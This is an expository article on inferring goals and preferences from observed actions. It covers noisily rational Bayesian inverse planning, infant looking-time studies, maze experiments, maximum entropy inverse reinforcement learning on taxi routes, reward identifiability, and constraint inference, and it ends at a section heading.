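# Inferring Goals from Observed Actions: Legible Robot Motion, Teaching by Demonstration and Autonomous Cars

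## How an observer infers a goal from an action

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. When a colleague stands up with an empty mug, for example, others in the room can tell where she is going. Psychologists study goal inference in infants and adults, and computer scientists build it into machines that work around people. Roboticists also use it in reverse, to design robots whose goals people can infer from their movements. Nearly all of these researchers assume that agents act more or less efficiently towards what they want.

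When a hand starts to move across a table with two objects on it, an observer might try to infer which object it is reaching for. If she already knows it is reaching for the object on the right, she might instead try to predict how it will move. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) use psychologists' terms for these inferences, "action-to-goal" and "goal-to-action". They call a robot's motion legible when it makes an unknown goal easy to infer, and predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.

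To judge which object is the goal of a movement, an observer needs some idea of how the movement would look for each object. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this inference to vision. Graphics software turns a scene into an image, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Likewise, a planner turns a goal into actions, and an observer with a rough model of planning can work backwards from the actions to the goal, which is why the method is called inverse planning.

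### The noisily rational model

A *trajectory* is the sequence of positions the hand passes through. A *cost function* assigns each trajectory a number, which is higher for worse trajectories; the simplest choice is the length of the path. *Reward* is the negative of cost. A *goal* is a state the agent is trying to bring about, such as the hand closing on the right-hand object. The *prior* is the probability the observer gives each goal before seeing any movement.

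Researchers usually describe the planning problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent in each state, what those actions lead to, and what they cost. Baker and colleagues illustrate it with golf. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, its outcome depends partly on luck, and every shot has a cost of 1. A good plan gets the ball into the hole in the fewest expected shots from wherever it lies.

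A perfectly rational agent would take the cheapest trajectory every time. Real hands wobble, and an observer who ruled out every imperfect path would soon have no explanation left for anything. The noisily rational model therefore gives every trajectory some chance, with worse ones exponentially less likely:

P(trajectory | goal) ∝ exp(−cost / λ)

Here λ is the noise parameter. The agent almost always takes the best path when λ is close to 0, and might do nearly anything when λ is very large. With λ = 1, a path one unit longer than another is about 2.7 times less likely; with λ = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times less likely. The principle of maximum entropy, which Dragan and Srinivasa adopt, justifies the exponential shape. Baker and colleagues apply the same kind of rule to each step instead of to the whole path. Their parameter β is in effect 1/λ, so a high β means little noise.

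Bayes' rule then turns the model round. The probability of a goal, given the path so far, is proportional to the goal's prior times the probability of seeing that path if the goal were the true one. To get the second factor, Dragan and Srinivasa take all the trajectories from the start to the goal, weight each by its probability, and ask what share of that weight belongs to trajectories that begin with the observed piece. There are infinitely many trajectories to add up, so they let the cheapest one stand in for each sum. After that step the formula is short:

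P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour / λ)

The detour is the extra cost of reaching the goal by way of the observed path. It equals the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of getting from the current position to the goal, minus the lowest cost of getting from the start to the goal. Without the subtraction, an observer would judge a distant object less likely to be the goal than a near one just because it was farther away, even while the hand moved straight at it. Dragan and Srinivasa's version is equivalent to setting λ = 1.

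An observer can use the same reasoning to infer a reward function instead of an end point. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) estimates the reward function that best explains demonstrated behaviour. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory from which a learner infers what to do or what to aim for.

### A worked example

In this example, the hand starts at (0, 0), with one object at (1, 4) on the right and another at (−1, 4) on the left. Cost is path length, λ = 1, and the observer has no reason beforehand to favour either object. The best path to each object is a straight line of length 4.12.

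Now the hand moves straight towards the right-hand object. Halfway there, at (0.5, 2), it has travelled 2.06 units. Finishing the trip takes another 2.06, so the detour for that goal is zero. Going to the left-hand object instead would take another 2.5 units, for a total of 4.56 against 4.12 for the direct route, so the detour for that goal is 0.44. Since exp(−0.44) is about 0.645, the probability of the right-hand goal is 1 / (1 + 0.645), or 0.61.

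| Share of the path covered | Position of the hand | Detour for the left goal | Probability of the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | (0.25, 1) | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Half | (0.5, 2) | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Three quarters | (0.75, 3) | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| All | (1, 4) | 2.00 | 0.88 |

So the observer learns fairly little from much of the most efficient path. The two objects are so close together that a good path to one starts out as a fairly good path to the other. The last row looks odd because the observer still gives 12% to the left-hand object when the hand is already touching the right-hand one. The formula treats the touch as one more point on a path that might continue, whereas a person would notice that the hand had stopped.

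The inference also depends on what the observer assumes beforehand. At the halfway point, an observer who assumes λ = 0.1 gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.99, because such a precise agent would hardly ever accept a detour of 0.44. An observer who assumes λ = 5 gives it only 0.52, having learned almost nothing from the movement. If λ is 1 but the observer initially considers the left object twice as likely, the observer still slightly favours the left at halfway and gives the right-hand goal 0.44.

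### Infants who expect efficient action

Some of the earliest evidence that people reason this way comes from babies. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) describe the underlying idea as a "principle of rational action", by which a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances.

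Infants cannot rate probabilities, so experimenters measure how long they look. They show a baby the same event until she loses interest, then change something. If she looks longer, they infer that she did not expect what she saw. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method with 12-month-olds, and later work extended it to nine-month-olds. The infants watched an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over an obstacle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. In one test film the small circle still jumped exactly as before, and in the other it moved straight to the large circle. Infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it repeatedly and the straight path was new.

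A control film tested whether infants simply like looking at pointless jumps. It placed the obstacle behind the ball, so that the jump never served a purpose, and the looking pattern disappeared. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) reviews this experiment and later ones, and argues that infants relate the action, the end state and the physical surroundings, and can infer any one of them from the other two.

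In one film, for instance, a large ball chased a small one through a scene with a gap that only the small ball could fit through, so the large ball had to go round. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the experimenters widened the gap and the large ball still went round. They also looked longer at an ending in which the small ball stopped and the large one ran past it and left. Both results make sense if the infants had inferred that the large ball's goal was to catch the small one, though they never saw it do so. Another film showed a ball jumping over an area hidden by a screen. When the screen came away, 12-month-olds looked longer at empty space than at an obstacle. Physics doesn't require an obstacle there, and the only reason to expect one is that the jump would otherwise have been wasted effort.

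Experiments with human hands also support this, though some are weaker evidence than they first appear. Amanda Woodward showed six-month-olds a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two toys, and then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the new toy in the old place than when it reached for the old toy in the new place. Csibra points out that this shows that infants connect a grasp with an object, but not that they see the reach as a *means* of getting it. Efficiency plays a clearer role in a study of imitation, in which fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Infants tended to copy her when her hands had been free, but only a minority did when she had been clutching a blanket round her shoulders, apparently because her hands were busy and theirs were not.

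The 1995 paper described its infants as taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires. Csibra and Gergely later defended a simpler explanation, in which an infant can predict everything in these films by comparing the action with the goal and the visible obstacles, without attributing any thoughts to a circle. They concede that their data cannot rule out such attributions. Their explanation fits the formula above rather well, because the formula also leaves out beliefs and measures detours on the table as it really is.

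### Adults watching mazes

Researchers can tell from looking times which of two events surprised a baby, but not whether her expectations change in line with Bayes' rule. To test this, Baker and colleagues studied adults, who can report their expectations as numbers.

Sixteen people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched films of a dot moving through a simple maze, a grid 17 squares wide and nine high with three marked destinations, A, B and C. They were told that the dot was an intelligent alien that could not walk through walls. Each of the 99 films paused partway, with the dot's trail still on the screen, and the viewer rated how likely each destination was. To compute the detours, the models counted a step along the grid as 1 and a diagonal step as √2.

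A wall rose from the bottom of the maze. It was solid in some films and had a gap in others. When the wall was solid, an alien going around it could equally well be heading for A, in the upper right corner, or B, in the lower right. When the wall had a gap, the shortest way to B was through it. If the alien ignored the gap and went around, people rated B as a less likely goal than they did in the solid-wall film, even though the alien's movements were identical in both.

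The researchers compared four models of what viewers might be doing. They give an example that helps distinguish the models, in which a woman walking down the street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way.

- *One fixed goal.* The agent heads for a single place until it gets there. The woman is simply erratic, because this model can explain any detour only as noise.
- *Changing goals.* After every step there is some chance that the agent switches to another goal. The woman has changed her mind.
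- *Subgoals.* The agent may visit an intermediate place on the way. The woman had a letter to post.
- *A simple heuristic.* The goal is probably whatever the agent's latest step moved towards. Mathematically this is the changing-goals model with the chance of a switch turned up to its maximum, so that the past no longer counts.

In one of two further experiments, 16 people saw a longer stretch of path and then judged which destination the alien had "had in mind" at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people saw up to four complete journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, cross-validated so that more flexible models gain no unfair advantage.

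| Model | Goal during the journey | Goal in retrospect | Prediction of a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | **0.97** | **0.95** | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | **0.96** |
| Simple heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Inverse planning's 0.97 is impressive, but it is barely higher than the 0.96 for a heuristic that uses only the last step. On most films all four models made similar predictions. The difference between inverse planning and the heuristic came from a few films in which the latest step fitted A and B equally well but the earlier path did not. In one, the alien had gone round a wall with a gap in it, and people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them about equal. So viewers do combine evidence from the whole path, at least when the earlier steps help distinguish the goals.

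The third experiment separates the models far more clearly. When an alien repeatedly detoured through the same empty square from different starting points, people came to expect it to pass through that square again, and they expected this more strongly when the detour was longer. Only the subgoal model reproduced this pattern. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, and the changing-goals model represented each detour as a temporary change of goal.

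No single model performed best in every experiment, which Baker and colleagues call a puzzle. They suggest that viewers also infer what *kind* of goal they are dealing with. To support this, they calculated which model best accounted for the aliens' movements in each experiment, without using people's ratings, and each time it was also the model that best matched those ratings. The explanation is reasonable, though they proposed it after seeing the results. It also hints at a danger they acknowledge in the whole approach, which is that a model with enough subgoals can explain any path. The prior guards against this by making a complicated goal less probable to begin with, so such a goal becomes the best explanation only if it accounts for a good deal of movement that would otherwise seem wasteful.

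In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model needed a noise level equivalent to λ = 2 to match people, whereas the changing-goals model needed only 0.5 for the same films. A model with few kinds of goal has to treat as noise some actions that a model with more kinds could explain, so its fitted λ is higher. A large fitted λ can therefore mean either that the agent is sloppy or that the observer's list of possible reasons is too short.

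The participants in these studies were small samples from one university, who watched simple mazes and were told that the dots were agents with goals. More recent work has found similar results in richer scenes. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) addresses both of the questions about the reaching hand. In some trials, people saw an action on an arrangement of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the agent wanted. In others, they saw the arrangements before and after, and judged which first action had led from one to the other. A planning model correlated with their judgements at 0.88, clearly better than the alternative heuristics.

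Even when a model fits observers' judgments well, the mental process behind those judgments remains uncertain. Observers might hold a theory that agents act efficiently, or they might just imagine what they would do themselves, relying on their own ability to plan efficiently. Baker and colleagues note that their models are compatible with either account. They propose measuring how observers themselves plan in a given setting and testing whether that predicts how they interpret others' actions.

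### Where the model strains

The oldest difficulty in inferring goals is that the person acting may have false beliefs. Suppose a woman wants coffee and goes to the cupboard on the left, not knowing that her flatmate has moved the jar to the one on the right. An observer who judges her route by where the jar really is will conclude that she probably wants something else. Csibra and Gergely say that inferring goals from the actual situation fails in such cases, and in pretend play as well. The maze experiments avoided the problem because their models assumed that the alien could see everything.

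The observer can correct this by inferring the agent's belief together with its goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a choice rule of the same exponential form, except that the agent weighs the estimated cost of its plan from the state it *believes* it is in. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes the agent with a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has only a belief about the state and updates it from what it observes. Modelling the belief lets the observer explain the trip to the wrong cupboard. But the observer must now infer two unknowns from one movement, and a wish for coffee plus a false belief predicts the same steps as a wish for whatever really is in that cupboard. To tell them apart, the observer needs further evidence, such as whether the woman was in the room when the jar moved.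 Inferring both also takes much more computation, and because exact planning in such problems is intractable, modellers have to approximate.

Habits can also mislead an observer. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, cite extensive evidence that people often act out of habit, which depends on past reinforcement and not on a plan. A driver taking the family to the beach on a Saturday may turn towards the office out of habit, and an observer could wrongly infer that the driver is going to work. Raising λ does not really help, because noise scatters actions in all directions, while a habit pushes them the same way every time, which the model treats as evidence of a goal. The third maze experiment cannot distinguish habits from goals either, since an alien that always passes through the same empty square may want something there or may just always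 go that way.

The true goal may also be one that the observer has not thought of. Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates on the list, whether or not the true goal is among them. In the example with two objects on the table, if the hand slides sideways along the near edge to (4, 0), it approaches neither object. This path is a long detour to either one, 4.9 for the object on the right and 6.3 for the one on the left. Yet with λ = 1 the formula gives the right-hand object a probability of 0.80, which is higher than the 0.61 it gets when the hand is halfway along the straight line to it.

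Dragan and Srinivasa found, however, that as a robot's motion became very inefficient, people watching it became more inclined to believe that it was going for neither object. An extra hypothesis, "something else", would capture this, but the observer would then have to decide how probable a sideways slide is under "something else", which has no cost function. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. It instead searches through open-ended computer programs that describe what the demonstrator might be trying to do.

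An incomplete list of possible *actions* weakens the inference in a similar way. People lowered their ratings for B because they could see on the screen the gap in the wall and the shortcut that the alien had passed up. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) stresses that in ordinary life the observer has to think of the alternatives, because an action is informative only in comparison with what the agent could have done instead. For example, a host learns something from a guest leaving a party without saying goodbye only if the host can imagine the guest saying it.

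## Learning drivers' preferences from taxi routes

A road map shows every route a driver could have taken but didn't. A computer program can learn from drivers' choices in two ways. In *behavioural cloning*, it learns which way drivers usually turn at each junction and turns the same way. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it estimates what the drivers were trading off, such as time against the nuisance of a left turn, and then plans its own routes.

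Cloning works well where demonstrations are plentiful, but it has nothing to copy at a junction that none of the drivers passed through. It also works less well on long trips, because one wrong turn takes the program to a street with fewer demonstrations, where another wrong turn is more likely. According to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a trip might quadruple the loss. Experts can reduce the problem by correcting the program where it goes wrong.

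A reward function carries over to new roads more easily than cloned behavior, because it scores roads by their features. A program that has learned how much drivers dislike left turns and slow streets can estimate how much they would dislike a street it has no data on. It can also use the same preferences for every destination, whereas a program that clones drivers' behavior has to learn a separate set of turns for each one. If an accident blocks a bridge, the program with a reward function can add a large penalty for crossing it and plan again. Cloning would need new demonstrations, since a blocked bridge can change the best turn at a junction miles away.

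### The taxi data

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn the preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from their routes. They used GPS to record over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving by 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks. They matched the readings to a road map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough. Finding where a trip ends is harder with taxis than with most cars, because dropping off a passenger can look like waiting at a long red light. They threw out about 30% of the trips as too short, noisy or circular, learned from a fifth of the rest, and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

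The map has over 300,000 road segments, which serve as the states of a Markov decision process, and over 900,000 possible moves from one segment to the next. Twenty-two numbers describe each route. Most are miles driven, by type of road, by speed and by number of lanes, and the others count turns of each kind, from hard left to hard right. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that the program has to find. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed rewards of this form, with driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down by hand.

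The researchers simplified considerably by using a single set of weights for all 25 drivers and all destinations. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same team asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places under six conditions, such as rush hour and fresh snow. No route got more than eight votes under any condition, and only six students stuck to one route throughout. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that at most two students preferred under any condition. The paper also cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 real trips followed the route that a commercial planner calculated to be fastest. Drivers' preferences therefore involve more than travel time, but some differ from driver to driver, and a shared set of weights can only average over those differences.

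### How the program finds the weights

Abbeel and Ng showed that the program doesn't need to know the drivers' true weights to do as well as they do. If its routes contain the same amount of each feature as theirs on average, the total cost must also be the same, whatever the weights are. For example, if a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the program's routes for the same trips should also average 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges. The algorithm works towards this match by trial and error:

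1. Guess a weight for each feature.
2. For each training trip, compute how probable every route between its start and its destination is under those weights.
3. Add up how much of each feature those routes contain on average, and compare this with what the drivers did.
4. Raise the cost of any feature that the predicted routes contain too much of, lower the cost of any feature they contain too little of, and return to step 2 until the two sets of counts agree.

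Listing every route in step 2 would take far too long, so the program works backwards from the destination, computing the combined weight of all the ways to finish the trip from each road segment. It then works forwards from the start to find how often each segment would be used.

Many ways of driving would match the counts. A program could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that one drive in circles until it had covered 136 miles of interstate and crossed 12 bridges. Ziebart and colleagues exclude such solutions with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the principle is to choose the most even distribution over routes that still matches the counts. Any other choice would favour some routes without evidence from the counts.

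This principle leads to the exponential formula of the noisily rational model. The entropy of a distribution over routes is −Σ P ln P. At its maximum, moving a little probability from some routes to others must leave the entropy unchanged, as long as the move keeps the average feature counts the same. That can hold for every such move only if ln P is a constant minus a weighted sum of the route's features. If we call the weighted sum the cost and take exponentials, we get

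P(route) ∝ exp(−cost)

which is the noisily rational model with λ = 1. The same weights also make the drivers' recorded routes as probable as this formula allows. On a road network, where a turn always leads to the same street, this search has no false peaks for the algorithm to get stuck on.

Suppose two routes to the station differ only by one left turn, and drivers take the route without it 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so exp(cost of the turn) = 4, and the cost is ln 4, or about 1.39. The algorithm would find this value step by step. At a cost of 0, it predicts the turn on 50% of trips, which is too many, so it raises the cost. At 1 it predicts 27%, still too many, and at 2 it predicts 12%, too few. It settles at 1.39, where the prediction is 20%. It can then predict choices in a part of town where one of two otherwise equal routes has two extra left turns. The odds against that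 route should be 16 to 1, so drivers should take it about 6% of the time.

The turn's cost of 1.39 means little until it is compared with other costs. An observer can learn only the ratio of cost to noise, so with λ = 2 the same choices would imply a cost of 2.77. If a minute of driving costs 2.8 when the turn costs 1.39, drivers will accept about half a minute of extra driving to avoid the turn. Ziebart and colleagues likewise converted their learned costs into seconds.

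### How well it predicted routes

For each test trip, the researchers gave the program the start and the destination and compared its most probable route with the one the driver took. They ran four other methods on the same trips:

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
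| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route, using the junction model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | **78.8%** | **53.0%** |

*Maximum margin planning* searches for weights that make the driver's route better than every alternative by a clear margin. This works poorly when drivers are imperfect, because there may be no weights that make all their routes the best.

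The junction model applies the exponential rule to each turn instead of to the whole route, much as the maze models of Baker and colleagues do. As a result, equally good routes can get different probabilities because of where the roads fork. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and the first junction separates one of them from the other two, which divide later. The junction model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and these percentages can change on the way back from B to A. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

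The researchers report that maximum entropy's lead is statistically significant on every measure. The lead is fairly small, though, at about one percentage point of shared distance over the best alternative. Its gain over predicting the fastest route is larger, and all the methods that learn drivers' preferences achieve a good part of that gain.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* also compares its maximum entropy model with behavioural cloning. The cloning programs predicted each turn from counts of what drivers had done at that junction, given either the last few roads they had driven or their destination. The best program predicted the next turn correctly 86.2% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the maximum entropy model and 46.4% for random guessing. The maximum entropy model also used traffic reports and the time of day, but it still reached 91.0% without them.

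The gap is much wider for whole routes. Cloning matched at least 90% of the distance on only 30% of trips, fewer than the 44% for the fastest route, while the maximum entropy model managed 61%. This is about what one would expect when small errors add up. If mistakes were independent, a program that is right 86% of the time would get ten turns in a row right on about 23% of trips, and a program that is right 93% of the time would do so on about 49%. (The 61% is not directly comparable with the 53% in the table, because the companion study learned from 80% of the trips instead of 20% and gave each road segment an adjustable cost of its own.)

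More precise information about the destination made cloning less accurate. The researchers divided the map into a grid and gave the cloning program the cell each driver was heading for. The program predicted 85.8% of turns correctly when one cell covered the whole map, which gave it no information about the destination, but only 59.3% with four million cells. Accuracy fell because the training data contained hardly any examples of a driver at a given junction heading for a given cell.

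### Guessing the destination

A navigation device could warn a driver about a traffic jam ahead without asking where she is going, if it could infer her destination from the first part of her route. With learned costs, this is the same calculation as for the hand reaching across the table, except that the taxi program can add up all the routes instead of letting the cheapest one stand in for them:

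P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × (weight of all routes from here) / (weight of all routes from the start)

Each route to a destination has a weight of exp(−cost). In one example with five possible destinations, a taxi heads west, which practically rules out the three in the east. The route does little to distinguish between the other two, so the program relies mainly on how often taxis go to each.

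In a harder test, the program was not given the possible destinations, and the researchers measured how far its guess was from the true destination on 1,881 trips. They compared the program with a cloning program and with their own version of Predestination, an earlier system that also assumes drivers head efficiently towards their goals but uses squares on a grid instead of roads.

| Average error in kilometres | 10% of trip seen | 40% | 60% | 90% |
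|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Predestination | 8.7 | 5.3 | **4.5** | 3.7 |
| Maximum entropy | **6.7** | **5.0** | 4.7 | **3.3** |

Assuming efficiency clearly helps, since both programs that do so perform much better than cloning. Detailed road costs help mostly at the beginning of a trip. Even then, the maximum entropy program does well only if it predicts the average of the possible destinations, weighted by probability. If it predicts the single most probable destination after 10% of the trip, its error is 11.2 km. Taxi drivers' destinations are also unusually hard to predict, because they go to many more places than most people do.

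### Many rewards fit the same routes

A program can predict a driver's route well without having found the driver's real reasons. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had already pointed out that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route equally good, and therefore optimal. They suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the largest margin.

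The noisily rational model rules out the zero reward by itself, because it predicts that drivers who don't care will take both routes to the station equally often. Drivers' mistakes also help the observer work out how much they dislike the left turn. If they avoided it every time, an observer who took them to be perfect planners would know that they disliked it, but not whether they disliked it as much as one extra second of driving or ten extra minutes. An observer who assumes the right amount of noise can work this out from the 80%. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that noisy demonstrations leave fewer possible rewards than perfect ones.

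Even so, some ambiguity remains about drivers' costs. If entering the city centre added five units to a route's cost and leaving subtracted five, the cost of every route between the same two places would change by the same amount. Drivers would choose the same routes as before, so no number of recorded trips could show whether these adjustments exist. The taxi study has a similar ambiguity because it counts each mile three times, by road type, by speed and by number of lanes. If we add 1 to the cost of a mile on every type of road and subtract 1 from the cost of a mile at every speed, no route's total changes. The learned cost of "interstate" is therefore not very meaningful without the costs for speed and number of lanes.

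How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues show that, for most kinds of data, it does no harm if the program only has to find the best behaviour in the same environment. It can do a lot of harm in a changed one. If the reward may depend on where an action leads, and actions lead somewhere different in the new environment, the learned reward there could be almost anything. So the claim that rewards carry over to new roads needs the extra assumption that a road's reward depends only on the listed features, with the same weights everywhere.

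One remedy is to observe the same preferences in several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for noisy agents, two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Observing the agent under two different discount factors, which set how much less a delayed reward counts, can also be enough. Another remedy is to ask people which of two routes is better. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can in theory resolve almost all the ambiguity about the reward, but only if the data are unlimited and people's errors follow the exponential rule exactly.

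### Preferences and mistakes

All of these remedies assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

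For the taxi drivers, at least three explanations fit equally well:

- They dislike left turns and are fairly good at avoiding them.
- They love left turns and are terrible at getting them.
- They want nothing at all, and just happen to drive this way.

More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They prove that the sensible explanation isn't simpler than its opposite in any useful sense, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols. They also show that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. One such explanation gives each action a reward of 1 if the person takes it and 0 otherwise, and treats the person as perfectly rational. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation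 is more complicated than these, citing the variety of human biases and the disagreements over what counts as rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that these don't come from the behaviour itself. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. The taxi study assumes that drivers mostly keep their costs down. This is fairly safe for professionals with an average of 13 years' experience driving around a city they know. It would be less safe for someone's diet or savings, where people keep repeating the same mistakes, which mislead the model just as habits do.

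Drivers might also be making fewer mistakes than the model assumes. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) supposes that they always choose the best route, and that their choices look random only because the observer can't see all of their reasons. It derives maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a special case. Both accounts can explain why drivers make the left turn 20% of the time, but they lead to different advice. A navigation device should steer a driver away from the turn if it is a mistake, but not if she is avoiding a delivery van in the other road. Rules can also explain what looks like a preference, as when a driver avoids a street because it is closed to taxis. The next section covers such constraints.

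More realistic models of behaviour can reduce these errors. Some researchers have modelled people who overvalue immediate rewards or dislike risk, and others have tried to learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no such model will ever be completely right, so they study how wrong a model can be before it leads to a wrong reward. They cite experiments in which an inaccurate model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate one reduced them. Better models don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, though, because someone still has to decide which behaviour counts as a bias.

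### Google Maps and robots

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* later scaled up the taxi method, learning from 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. Google's existing method chose routes by travel time, plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, and matched drivers' exact routes 42.8% of the time. Using learned preferences raised this to 49.6%. The best algorithm considers all routes for the first ten steps and only the most preferred one after that, which the paper suggests may be closer to how people plan. It is also much faster to train, but in a test on nine cities a modern version of the 2008 method was only about 0.2 percentage points less accurate.

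Rewards that the program learned in one region predicted routes less well in others, so drivers' preferences seem to vary from place to place. The most accurate version of the program also had a separate adjustable reward for every road segment. In Nottingham, this let it correct a mistake in the map, which listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. But a reward specific to one road can't help predict routes on others, and this correction had nothing to do with drivers' preferences. The researchers accept that some of what their program learns will not reflect people's real preferences.

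The most prominent robotics systems that learn from demonstrations, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, both from 2025, rely mainly on behavioural cloning rather than inferring preferences. Given camera images and an instruction, such as to put a cup in the sink, they produce movements like those of the people who operated robots in the demonstrations. The instruction states the goal, so the policy does not have to infer one. It also learns no explicit reward that a planner could use elsewhere, so developers rely on large and varied sets of demonstrations to cover new kitchens and new cups. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* is closer to the taxi study because it infers the reasons behind a demonstration before deciding how to act.

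## Inferring constraints from what demonstrators avoid

A constraint is a state, action or feature that an agent must avoid whatever the reward. In *constraint inference*, a program can sometimes infer a constraint from the good options that people pass up. For example, a taxi driver may avoid a street because it is closed to taxis, but a program that explains all her choices by her preferences will infer that she dislikes the street.

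In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a model that allows too much and look for constraints that would explain why people don't behave as it predicts. For example, a general model of driving might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates at more than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. The method treats both the legal limit and the physical one as constraints.

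The program has to know the reward beforehand. The reward might be generic, such as getting to the goal quickly, or estimated from people's behaviour before the constraint existed. If the program knew neither the reward nor the constraints, it would face the same ambiguity as with the taxi routes. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

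### Four routes and a missing shortcut

Suppose four routes lead to a goal, with costs of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and λ = 1. Two demonstrators take one of the cost-3 routes and a third takes the other. Either all three happened not to take the cost-2 route, or something prevented them from taking it. The table shows each route's probability under the noisily rational model.

| Cost of the route | Nothing forbidden | Cost-2 route forbidden | Cost-2 and cost-4 routes forbidden |
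|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 7% | 16% | 0% |

Forbidding the most efficient route makes each of the others 2.15 times as likely, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The three demonstrations together are then about 9.9 times as likely (2.15³) as they would be if the route were open, so they favour the constraint by 9.9 to 1. If the route were open, all three demonstrators would take other routes about 10% of the time.

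These odds depend on how careful the demonstrators are. They rise to 89 to 1 with λ = 0.5 and fall to 2.9 to 1 with λ = 5, because careless demonstrators often miss the best route anyway. The odds also don't account for how common constraints are. Scobee and Sastry assume beforehand that every set of constraints is equally likely, but if one route in 20 is closed, odds of 9.9 to 1 raise the probability of a closure to only 34%.

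The same reasoning works for any number of routes. The probability of a demonstration is exp(−cost / λ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the allowed routes. A constraint doesn't change the cost of the demonstrated route, so it can raise the demonstration's probability only by removing other routes from that sum. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out the routes with the highest total probability without ruling out any demonstration.

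Taken literally, this would lead the program to forbid everything that no demonstrator did. In the example, also forbidding the cost-4 route makes the demonstrations another 1.66 times as likely, even though the route's high cost is already an obvious reason to avoid it.

### Adding constraints one at a time

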